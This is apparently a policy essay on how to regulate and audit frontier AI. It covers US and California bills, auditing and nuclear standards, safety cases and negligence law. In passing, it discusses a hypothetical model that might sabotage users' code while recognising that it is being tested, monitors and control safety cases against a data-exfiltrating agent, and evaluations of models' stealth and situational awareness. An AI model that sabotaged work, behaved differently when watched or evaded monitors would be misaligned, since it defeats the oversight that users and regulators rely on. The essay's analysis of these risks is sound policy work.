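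The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained in a letter of "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In October, Conner still could not determine which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

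The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only", which fairly describes a developer's position. A company that has watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market will probably accept an invitation to show its next model to the NSA. But a licence usually comes with conditions that an applicant can read. The public does not know what this framework requires of a model, how sure officials must be that the model meets those requirements, or who loses if the tests are inconclusive.

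There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A published test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack might itself help an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen. These risks justify keeping the test questions secret, but they are a much weaker reason to hide the passing score. If the standard is secret, researchers don't know what to aim for, and officials can treat a company they dislike more harshly than its rivals without anyone being able to show it.

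The White House has also tried a softer approach. On the day of Warner's request, Trump and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. When asked why the executives should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump said they were "outstanding people". According to Roll Call, the document also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

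### Is an unmeetable standard just a ban?

A law that requires developers to show that their models are safe forbids frontier models if no developer can do so. Critics of SB 1047 argued roughly this, and Germany's Constitutional Court used similar reasoning about nuclear power in its Kalkar ruling. Legislators who want a technology to exist usually require less than certainty. American nuclear law, for example, requires "reasonable assurance".

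The Delaney Clause bars American regulators from approving any colour additive that causes cancer in people or animals. By the 1980s scientists could detect extremely small risks, and the FDA tried to approve a dye called Orange No. 17 because it estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) a federal appeals court held that the clause allowed no exception, however trivial the risk. Better science had made the standard harder to meet, even though the dye was no more dangerous than before. Something similar could happen with AI, because better tests will find more ways for models to fail.

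Calling a ban a standard encourages companies to claim more than they know and rewards those that do it best. Officials who do not really want a ban will also start making exceptions, and without an achievable standard to guide them, they may exempt the wrong companies. Both problems are worse if the law covers only release, because a developer that cannot get a certificate can still use the model internally.

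But some supporters would keep the law even if nobody can show that a model will not cause a catastrophe, because they see that as a reason not to build the model yet. *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. A Senate bill from Bernie Sanders would prohibit superintelligence outright. According to MeriTalk, it would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would therefore be temporary, at least on paper. Developers would also have a strong reason to pay for the science needed to show that a model is safe, since they could not sell their next model without it.

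The main question is how dangerous the next models are compared with what people would lose by waiting. If a system might kill millions, it is reasonable to make the developer bear the risk that evidence of its safety never arrives. The same rule is much harsher for a model whose worst likely failure is a planted bug, because it would deny people a useful product over a doubt that no company could remove. Statistics cannot settle which kind of model a law should assume. Legislators who intend a ban can say so and state what would lift it, as Sanders does, so voters can judge the ban itself.

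A regulator could still certify a model against some dangers and not others. It could certify, for example, that a model is far too weak to help with a particular weapon. If the model fails at the relevant tasks even after testers try hard to draw out the ability, that is moderately good evidence of such weakness. The invented developer might obtain this kind of certificate for some dangers, but not one stating that its model will not sabotage its users' work. Even if the model never noticed that it was being tested, 30,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out 100 failures a day.

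## What can an outside auditor vouch for?

A legislature that cannot get proof of safety might accept an outside expert's opinion instead. Accountants have given such opinions for well over a century, and they call the confidence behind one "reasonable assurance". American nuclear regulators use the same phrase, as did California's SB 1047 in June 2024. It means high but not absolute confidence, which accountants and nuclear regulators reach by comparing something with detailed requirements written beforehand.

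### Reasonable assurance in auditing

When accountants audit something other than a company's financial statements, such as its carbon emissions or computer security, they often follow a standard called ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised in 2013. It allows for two levels of confidence:

- For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then gives a positive opinion, for example that the company met the requirements in all material respects.
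- For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of error. The conclusion is negative: nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the company had failed to meet the requirements.

The standard attaches no percentage to either level, but it does set conditions for the requirements, which it calls criteria. They must be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Reliable means that different auditors who apply the criteria in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. An auditor's own expectations and experience do not qualify as criteria. An auditor can give assurance that a company's emissions fell by a tenth, because there are accepted rules for measuring carbon dioxide, but not that the company is kind to the planet, because there are no such rules for judging that claim.

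A clean alignment test is closer to limited assurance. The testers looked for sabotage and none came to their attention.

### Reasonable assurance in nuclear licensing

The Atomic Energy Act makes "adequate protection" of public health and safety a condition of a nuclear licence. Under its rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may let a plant operate only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can do so without endangering the public. In a 2009 decision on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the commission refused to equate reasonable assurance with 95 percent confidence or any other figure. It relied on technical judgement and on whether the plant complied with the commission's regulations.

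Those regulations are long and specific. One requires the operator of an ordinary water-cooled reactor to calculate what would happen if the reactor lost its coolant, and to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers who disagree about the calculation will still agree on what they are calculating.

Reasonable assurance does not mean that nothing will go wrong. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a permit to build a reactor near Detroit, although some safety questions were still open. Five years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

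Frontier AI has no agreed list of tests and no equivalent of 2,200 degrees. A law can still demand "reasonable assurance" that a model is safe, but it would be using the auditors' phrase without the criteria auditors need to give such an opinion.

### Three statements an auditor could sign

An auditor of an AI developer could sign any of three statements:

1. The developer followed its plan.
2. The plan, and the precautions taken under it, are adequate.
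3. The model is safe.

A fire inspector faces a similar choice. He can confirm from the records that a hotel held the fire drills it promised. With more expertise, he can judge whether its alarms and exits suit a building of that size, but he would be unwise to sign a statement that nobody will die in a fire there.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an outside auditor check every year whether they complied with their own frontier AI frameworks. An auditor who confirms that they did is making the first of the three statements.

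Outsiders who rely on California's SB 53 mostly see what a developer chooses to publish. An auditor with access to internal records can find out whether the promised tests took place, whether the results reached the person who approved the release, and whether the safeguards were switched on. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, and an annual audit might have found it sooner.

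However, a company that complies with a weak framework gets the same clean report as one that complies with a demanding framework, and the public may take "audited" to mean "safe". A vague framework is hard to break, so a developer that has one would also find the audit easy to pass. But if a framework promises only to "consider" test results, an auditor who took ISAE 3000 seriously would have to ask whether that was a suitable criterion, and could report that there was little to check.

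### A federal bill that asks about adequacy

Representative Jay Obernolte's federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would require the second statement as well. The bill has two tiers. A developer counts as "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A large developer would need a yearly audit of its compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents.

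A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The process would work like this:

1. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it would use. The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate.
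2. Once hired, the organisation assesses the developer continuously, including its internal use of models. It reports at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe how it is carrying out any recommended corrections, or intends to. The organisation then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
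5. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the organisation must send a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

The organisation must also refer any model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing.

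There is a large gap between "inadequate" and "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the bill, a very large developer would face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an organisation, refusing it access, missing a report or misrepresenting something important in one, but inadequate precautions are not a listed violation. A developer could apparently receive a damning opinion, describe the improvements it intends to make, and keep selling the model. The published report would embarrass the developer and might help someone sue it later.

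The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, so the bill might block the Illinois audits if it passed before 2028.

### Can anyone measure an "acceptable" level?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verification organisation would have to decide whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Act defines this as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a frontier model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The organisation would have to consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risk.

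Read as a comparison of expected values, this is easy to write down. If B is the anticipated benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, the precautions are acceptable when:

B > p × L

Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits over the next year. The smallest financial catastrophe the bill covers costs just over $1 billion. The model would pass even if it were certain to cause one every month, since twelve would cost about $12 billion.

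Now suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people. American agencies value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million, so the loss is at least $10 trillion, and the model passes only if the probability is below about 1 in 200. An assessor might reasonably refuse to put a price on lives, but the bill provides no other way to compare them with benefits.

Nobody can currently measure p well enough to use this test. Even METR's reviewers could give only a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. A method that can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 2,000 from a risk of 1 in 20 can't show whether a model's risk is above or below 1 in 200.

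The benefits are also a forecast, usually the developer's. The more optimistic the developer is about curing diseases, the more risk it may impose on everyone else. Nuclear law differs. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that adequate protection permits some risk, but that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must not consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate.

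Another problem is that the definition compares total benefits with total risk. If a model's benefits already outweigh its risk, the developer meets the definition without buying a $1 million monitor that would halve that risk.

Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, so the approach has precedent, but they have trials that measure both on the same patients. The bill's definition would work at the extremes. A model plainly too weak to help with any catastrophe would pass, and one that gives expert help with a pathogen to anyone after ten minutes of jailbreaking should fail. For models in between, the result of applying the bill's formula would be the assessor's professional opinion.

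### California moves towards embedded evaluators

California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, also creates independent verification organisations, but nobody has to hire one. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set out how a firm can qualify as one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors.

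Under an earlier draft of the law, a private body could have certified a model as safe enough, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If the model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The change was sensible because the presumption would have given developers legal protection based on a judgment that nobody yet knows how to make.

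*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a November state report that recommended going much further. Under its proposal, California itself would set baseline standards, and developers would need independent testing through training, development and deployment. If the state could write good baseline standards, auditors would have the criteria they now lack.

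Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary from her office, lists these duties and powers:

- Frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them.
- Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would have to accept "embedded evaluators", outside experts whom the state assigns to work inside the company.
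- Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition would cover loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026.
- The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a developer disclose information about one.

Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in *RTFB* and describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". He adds that the size threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's.

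The assessment before internal use matters because a check before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face hack.

An embedded evaluator can easily confirm that a developer made its risk assessment on time. It would have the same difficulty as a federal verification organisation in judging whether the assessment was adequate. The summary gives no level of risk at which the developer would have to stop.

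| Law or bill | What the outsider examines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer followed its plan | In law, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Whether the developer followed its plan | House bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Whether the precautions are adequate | House bill |
| California SB 813 | Whatever the client hires it to assess | In law, but voluntary |
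| California AB 1 | The developer's conduct, with room to question its risk assessments | Introduced on 7 December |

None of them would make an outsider sign a statement that a model is safe.

### What a safety case contains

An assessor who has to judge adequacy needs more than test results. In other dangerous industries, the operator often writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator breaks this claim into smaller and smaller ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check.

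The developer in the invented example might start with the claim that its model can work on customers' code without an unacceptable risk of serious sabotage. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The model seldom attempts sabotage. The evidence is the run of 30,000 clean tasks, which leaves room for an attempt in 1 task in 10,000.
- A monitor catches nearly every attempt. Suppose red-teamers make a copy of the model attempt sabotage on purpose, and the monitor misses 1 attempt in 100.
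- Few missed attempts do serious harm. Suppose the model cannot reach critical systems, engineers review important changes, and a study of past bugs suggests that 1 missed attempt in 1,000 would be serious.

Multiplying these gives one serious act per billion tasks, or about one every 1,000 days at a million tasks a day. A reviewer can challenge the claims one at a time. Since the model sometimes recognises tests, she might reject the first claim and assume that the model attempts sabotage in every real task, which raises the estimate to ten serious acts a day. She could also doubt the multiplication, because the attempts the monitor misses may be the same ones the engineers miss.

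### The record of safety cases in other industries

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators be required to demonstrate to a regulator that they had identified and controlled the major hazards. The operator knows its own platform best, and writing the safety case is supposed to make it think carefully about its hazards.

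In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), the lawyer who investigated, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*. Everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and did not tell its customer this when it handed over the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

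The Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, a company called QinetiQ, endorsed the work without properly reading the reports.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format encourages this, because people told to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it is unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Haddon-Cave was more sympathetic and wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would start from the danger.

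### Safety cases for AI

AI researchers have mostly written sketches and partial safety cases. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) considers a hypothetical agent that might try to smuggle secret data out of an AI company. The case rests on a red team's attempts to defeat the company's defences, and on claims that the red team is at least as capable as the agent and that the defences will work as well in real use as in the test. It does not depend on the agent being trustworthy.

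Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built part of an inability case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They argued that a model that could neither evade oversight nor reason well about its own situation could hardly cause severe harm by scheming, and the models of the time did poorly enough on their tests to support the argument. Such a case no longer holds once models improve enough. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's safety policy called for safety case reviews before certain releases and some large internal deployments.

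Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, with its eight main claims about misalignment, comes close to a full safety case for real models. Its format let METR's reviewers say which claims they believed and which they doubted, but it didn't specify how strong the whole argument had to be.

### Can experts recognise adequate safety work?

ISAE 3000 tests reliability by whether different auditors should reach consistent results, and it is reasonable to apply the same test to experts who judge AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured something related in *TASTE*, using 92 pairs of safety research proposals with experts' labels showing which proposal in each pair was better. They estimated that human experts would match the labels 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

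This is clearly better than guessing, but it would be worrying in a profession whose signature carried legal weight. If two assessors each matched the label 77 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 35 percent of pairs. A developer that disliked one assessor's opinion would have a fair chance of getting a different one from another assessor.

Under the same assumption, a panel of three experts would do better, and its majority view would match the label about 87 percent of the time. Real experts have read the same papers and often worked in the same places, so they would share some mistakes, and a panel would improve accuracy by less. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels, but only to advise on granting and revoking licences.

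*TASTE* is an imperfect guide to auditing. Choosing the more promising of two research ideas depends partly on taste, whereas an auditor would have months to study a real system and could run tests. But choosing between two proposals is easier than auditing in one respect, because it doesn't require deciding whether either is good enough.

AI models cannot yet fill the gap. The best model in the original study matched the labels 60 percent of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below chance.

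Experts are probably much better at spotting inadequate safety work than at confirming that it is adequate. One unmonitored system or one safeguard that fails within minutes is enough to justify an unfavorable report, and other experts can check the finding. A favorable report is justified only if there are no such flaws anywhere. A law could therefore give an auditor's specific criticisms immediate consequences while treating a clean opinion as weak evidence of safety.

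### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

AI evaluators generally audit systems on behalf of the companies that build them (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*), so an evaluator who upsets a client may lose the next contract. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators.

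SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for compliance audits and forbids the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other. For verification organisations, the Act leaves the details to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding. These rules would stop a developer from paying for a particular opinion, but the developer could still hire the licensed organisation that had been most lenient with its competitors.

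The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

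This supports AB 1's plan to have the state assign evaluators. But part of the effect probably came from the repeat measurements, which an AI regulator could not easily copy. A second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but no instrument can check whether an auditor was right that a developer's precautions were adequate.

Companies also pay their own financial auditors, and investors still rely on those audits, as defenders of company-paid AI auditors point out. But after the Enron scandal, Congress banned audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the firms. Financial auditors can also be sued over careless work. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would shield licensed verification organisations from almost all claims arising from a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have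 to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

The shield is defensible because a catastrophe could cost far more than any auditing firm is worth, so without protection few firms would take the job and insurers might refuse to cover them. Instead of liability, the bill relies on the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives organisations a good reason to record every weakness they find. But full immunity for mere carelessness seems generous given QinetiQ's performance, and a cap on damages would have addressed most of the insurers' concern.

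### Access and the supply of auditors

Auditors also need enough access. In the experiment where teams searched for a hidden aim in a language model, the one team that failed had no access to the training data. The FRONTIER Act gives verification organisations timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and requires them to report any important limits on that access. Developers may impose security rules, which is fair because a careless auditor with a copy of the weights would be dangerous. For compliance audits, these rules can include restrictions on taking notes.

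Embedded evaluators could watch decisions being made and hear arguments that are never written down, which visiting auditors can't do. But they might also come to see things as their hosts do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors may stay at one nuclear plant, partly to prevent this. California could rotate its evaluators too, if it can find enough of them.

The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest practical problem. People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them can earn far more by building them, and they move between employers. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. By the time the report came out in November, one member of the writing group had moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the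 group had moved to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they show how small the pool of qualified people is.

The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of verification organisations. Very large developers would have to hire one only after the government had licensed an organisation with room for a client, and they would have at least a year from then to do so. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never take effect. The bill would also require the Comptroller General's office, the government's auditor, to report each year on whether there are enough organisations and how independent they are.

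Few companies would meet the bill's spending threshold, so a few good auditing organisations might be enough. That would solve the shortage of auditors but make it harder for them to stay independent, because an organisation with only two possible clients would be under financial pressure to keep both.

### What an auditor could sign for the invented developer

The invented developer has a published plan and has followed it, so an auditor could sign the first statement with reasonable assurance. She would compare the plan with the records of the 30,000 tasks, check that somebody reviewed the safeguards that still fail, and look at what the outside evaluator did in three weeks. If the plan is precise, another auditor would probably reach the same conclusion.

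She could not confidently sign the second, but she could list specific defects. The plan may treat 30,000 clean tasks as strong evidence even though the model's output sometimes mentions that it is being tested. Some safeguards fail when users keep trying to get around them, and three weeks is a short time to test the rest. She could recommend a monitor that still works if the model is hiding something, and ask the developer to measure how often determined attackers succeed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have 14 days to reply.

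If the developer did all this, the auditor might judge its precautions adequate against planted bugs, which engineers can find and repair. To judge them adequate against a catastrophe, she would need an estimate of its probability, which the tests do not provide.

For the third statement, the auditor could honestly write only that she found no sabotage in the tests and that the model may have detected that it was being tested.

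## What does reasonable care require?

An auditor who cannot determine whether a model is safe can still say a good deal about how its developer behaved, and negligence law also judges behaviour. A court asks what a reasonable developer would have done given what this one knew or should have known. Wiener moved SB 1047 to a reasonable care standard in August 2024, and Senate negotiators returned to it two years later.

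Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused them harm. A defendant can breach the duty by acting carelessly or by failing to take a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken.

Acting in good faith is not enough to show reasonable care. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for five weeks that it might catch fire by itself, but he said he would "chance it". The haystack caught fire, and the fire spread to the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own judgement, but the judges held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent man. An AI developer likewise cannot defend a release just by showing that its staff sincerely believed the model was safe.

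### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The man who was supposed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been on board, he could have called for help in time to save it. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless, and he put the question as algebra. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss the accident would cause, the owner is negligent for omitting the precaution when:

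B < P × L

Hand decided that the owner should have had somebody on board during working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges. He did not put a number on any of the three quantities.

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent an AI accident costing $10 billion. If the accident has a 0.1 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $10 million, and the developer can reasonably do without the safeguard. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is $100 million, and reasonable care requires the safeguard. The threshold is 0.5 percent, where the expected loss equals the safeguard's cost.

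Safeguards rarely eliminate a risk, so P should strictly be the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of an accident. If this safeguard would prevent half of the accidents, the developer would have to adopt it only if the chance of an accident without it was above 1 percent.

If credible experts' estimates of P range from 0.01 percent to 10 percent, the expected loss ranges from $1 million to $1 billion. The safeguard would cost 50 times what it saves under the lowest estimate, but only one-twentieth of what it saves under the highest. The formula therefore can't determine whether the safeguard is required until someone chooses between the estimates.

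One option is to average the estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. High estimates dominate the average, so this usually favours buying the safeguard. Someone who gave the 10 percent estimate a one-in-twenty chance of being right, and otherwise treated the risk as zero, would still put the risk at 0.5 percent. But somebody has to choose the weights, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

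The same evidence can also lead to different verdicts depending on how jurors understand their task. A claimant who shows a one-in-twenty chance of a large risk loses if jurors ask whether the true risk was more likely than not above 0.5 percent, but might win if they ask whether a sensible company would have ignored that chance.

Hand had already written in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that the quantities in his formula were "practically not susceptible of any quantitative estimate". Judge Richard Posner, who popularized the formula, accepted in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987) that juries would be "intuiting rather than measuring" them. American juries seldom hear the formula. The judge usually tells them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

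Jurors can judge reasonable care fairly well by intuition in cases about car crashes and wet floors, because they have experience of driving cars and walking on wet floors. Hardly any juror will have supervised a frontier model, so the obvious substitute for experience is to look at what other developers do.

### When a whole industry falls short

Courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care. A company that did what its competitors did can argue that nobody had found a practical way to do better, and a company that did less will be expected to explain why. But this evidence isn't conclusive, and the classic case on that point is another of Hand's.

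In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. Other tugs had taken shelter after receiving radio forecasts of the storm, but neither of these two had a working radio. Their owner could point out that most tug companies did not supply one, although suitable radios were cheap and worked. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and that courts must decide in the end what care requires.

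OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack by saying that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab had identified, an argument Hand would have recognised. It is a fair complaint about which company the state chose to sue. California isn't suing for negligence, but in a negligence case the argument would be a weak defence and might even help the plaintiff by showing that OpenAI could foresee the problem.

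Some gaps that developers share are like the missing radios. Before the test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real company, an engineer could have found the mistaken internet connection by trying to open a web page from inside the test environment. That check takes almost no effort, and a court could find a developer careless for leaving it out even if no developer did it routinely.

Other gaps exist because nobody has the tool to close them. For example, no developer can reliably tell from a model's internals whether it has a hidden aim. Hand was writing about devices that the tug owners could have bought, but a court cannot blame a company for failing to use a method that nobody has invented. It could only ask the much harder question of whether the company should have gone ahead without one.

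Industry custom is also weaker evidence of reasonable care for AI than it was for tugs. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so industry practice may be whatever three or four competitors have settled on while racing each other.

### Do a developer's own warnings count against it?

Unlike the farmer with the haystack, AI companies have issued many of the warnings themselves. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, said he had resigned from Anthropic partly because AI's builders sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030 (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Reuters).

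American negligence law requires people who know more than most to use what they know, so a company that has publicly described a danger will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. A claimant could also use a developer's own estimate of the risk as P, such as an executive's statement that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent.

General warnings are limited evidence, however, because a claimant normally has to name a precaution the developer should have taken. The belief that AI could kill everyone is a reason for almost any precaution, so it does little to show that a developer should have bought a particular $50 million monitor. An engineer's note that a safeguard fails after an hour of attempts is far more damaging, because it identifies both the danger and what to fix.

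If warnings raise the care a developer owes, its lawyers may advise staff not to write any. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar problem after accidents. Under the rule, a claimant can't use a later repair to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Warnings given before an accident have no such protection. Transparency laws such as SB 53 somewhat reduce the temptation to keep quiet, since a developer that leaves a known problem out of its published report may be misleading the public.

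Courts should probably keep giving weight to specific warnings. If they stopped, a company could discover a fault, describe it accurately and then ignore it without legal consequences. A vague fear about the technology's future deserves much less weight, and a judge can explain that to a jury.

### Would licensed engineers do better?

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes a professional standard of care for AI engineers, like those for doctors, lawyers and civil engineers. Anyone building commercial AI products would need a licence. Engineers would have to train and show competence to get one, and follow technical and ethical guidelines to keep it. An engineer who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

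Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI during the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, and built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks. Researchers who later evaluated the tools found basic errors in training and testing. They concluded that none was ready for use on patients, though hospitals were already using them. Under Sharma's proposal, such errors in a system for life-or-death decisions would be malpractice.

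The most attractive part of Sharma's idea is moving control over design from companies to engineers. An engineer who thinks a model needs another month of testing is harder for a manager to overrule if she would lose her licence by agreeing to skip it, particularly if any replacement would be under the same rules. A profession could also write down what competent testing involves, which would give courts a firmer standard than the habits of a few companies.

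But deferring to professional standards can also excuse bad practice. Under *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee*, which English courts have followed since 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. The House of Lords later added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis. Many American states also let medical custom largely decide whether a doctor was negligent. This is close to the opposite of *The T.J. Hooper*. If courts treated AI engineers the same way, a safety gap shared by all the leading developers might no longer count as a breach.

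Courts occasionally find a profession's standard practice negligent. Eye doctors in Washington State did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had it. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight because her doctors found her glaucoma too late. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that they had been negligent even though they followed the custom, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The court could weigh the risk against the cost of the test because cases of glaucoma had been counted, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes.

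An exam for AI engineers could cover many settled matters, such as keeping test questions out of the training data and checking that a sandbox is closed. It could cover much less about judging alignment, since Baig and colleagues estimated that even experts would often choose wrongly between two safety proposals.

Responsibility is also easier to assign to a surgeon than to one of the hundreds of engineers who work on a frontier model. The engineer who filtered the training data may have done excellent work on a model that the company should never have released. Civil engineers handle this by having one licensed person sign the final drawings. An AI developer could appoint such a person, but she would have the same difficulty as the auditor in deciding what she could honestly sign.

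### Reasonable care in Colorado and Texas

Legislators can write reasonable care into a statute and say what counts as evidence of it. Colorado was the first to try this, with an AI Act that originally required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination" (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The Act dealt with unfair decisions in matters such as hiring and lending and did not address catastrophes.

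Colorado's Act included a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If the state's Attorney General sued a developer, the court would have assumed that the developer had used reasonable care as long as it had carried out the Act's specific duties, which were mostly to document the system and tell customers and the public about its risks. This would have given companies a checklist, but the state could still have won by proving that the developer had been careless, for example by ignoring an obvious danger.

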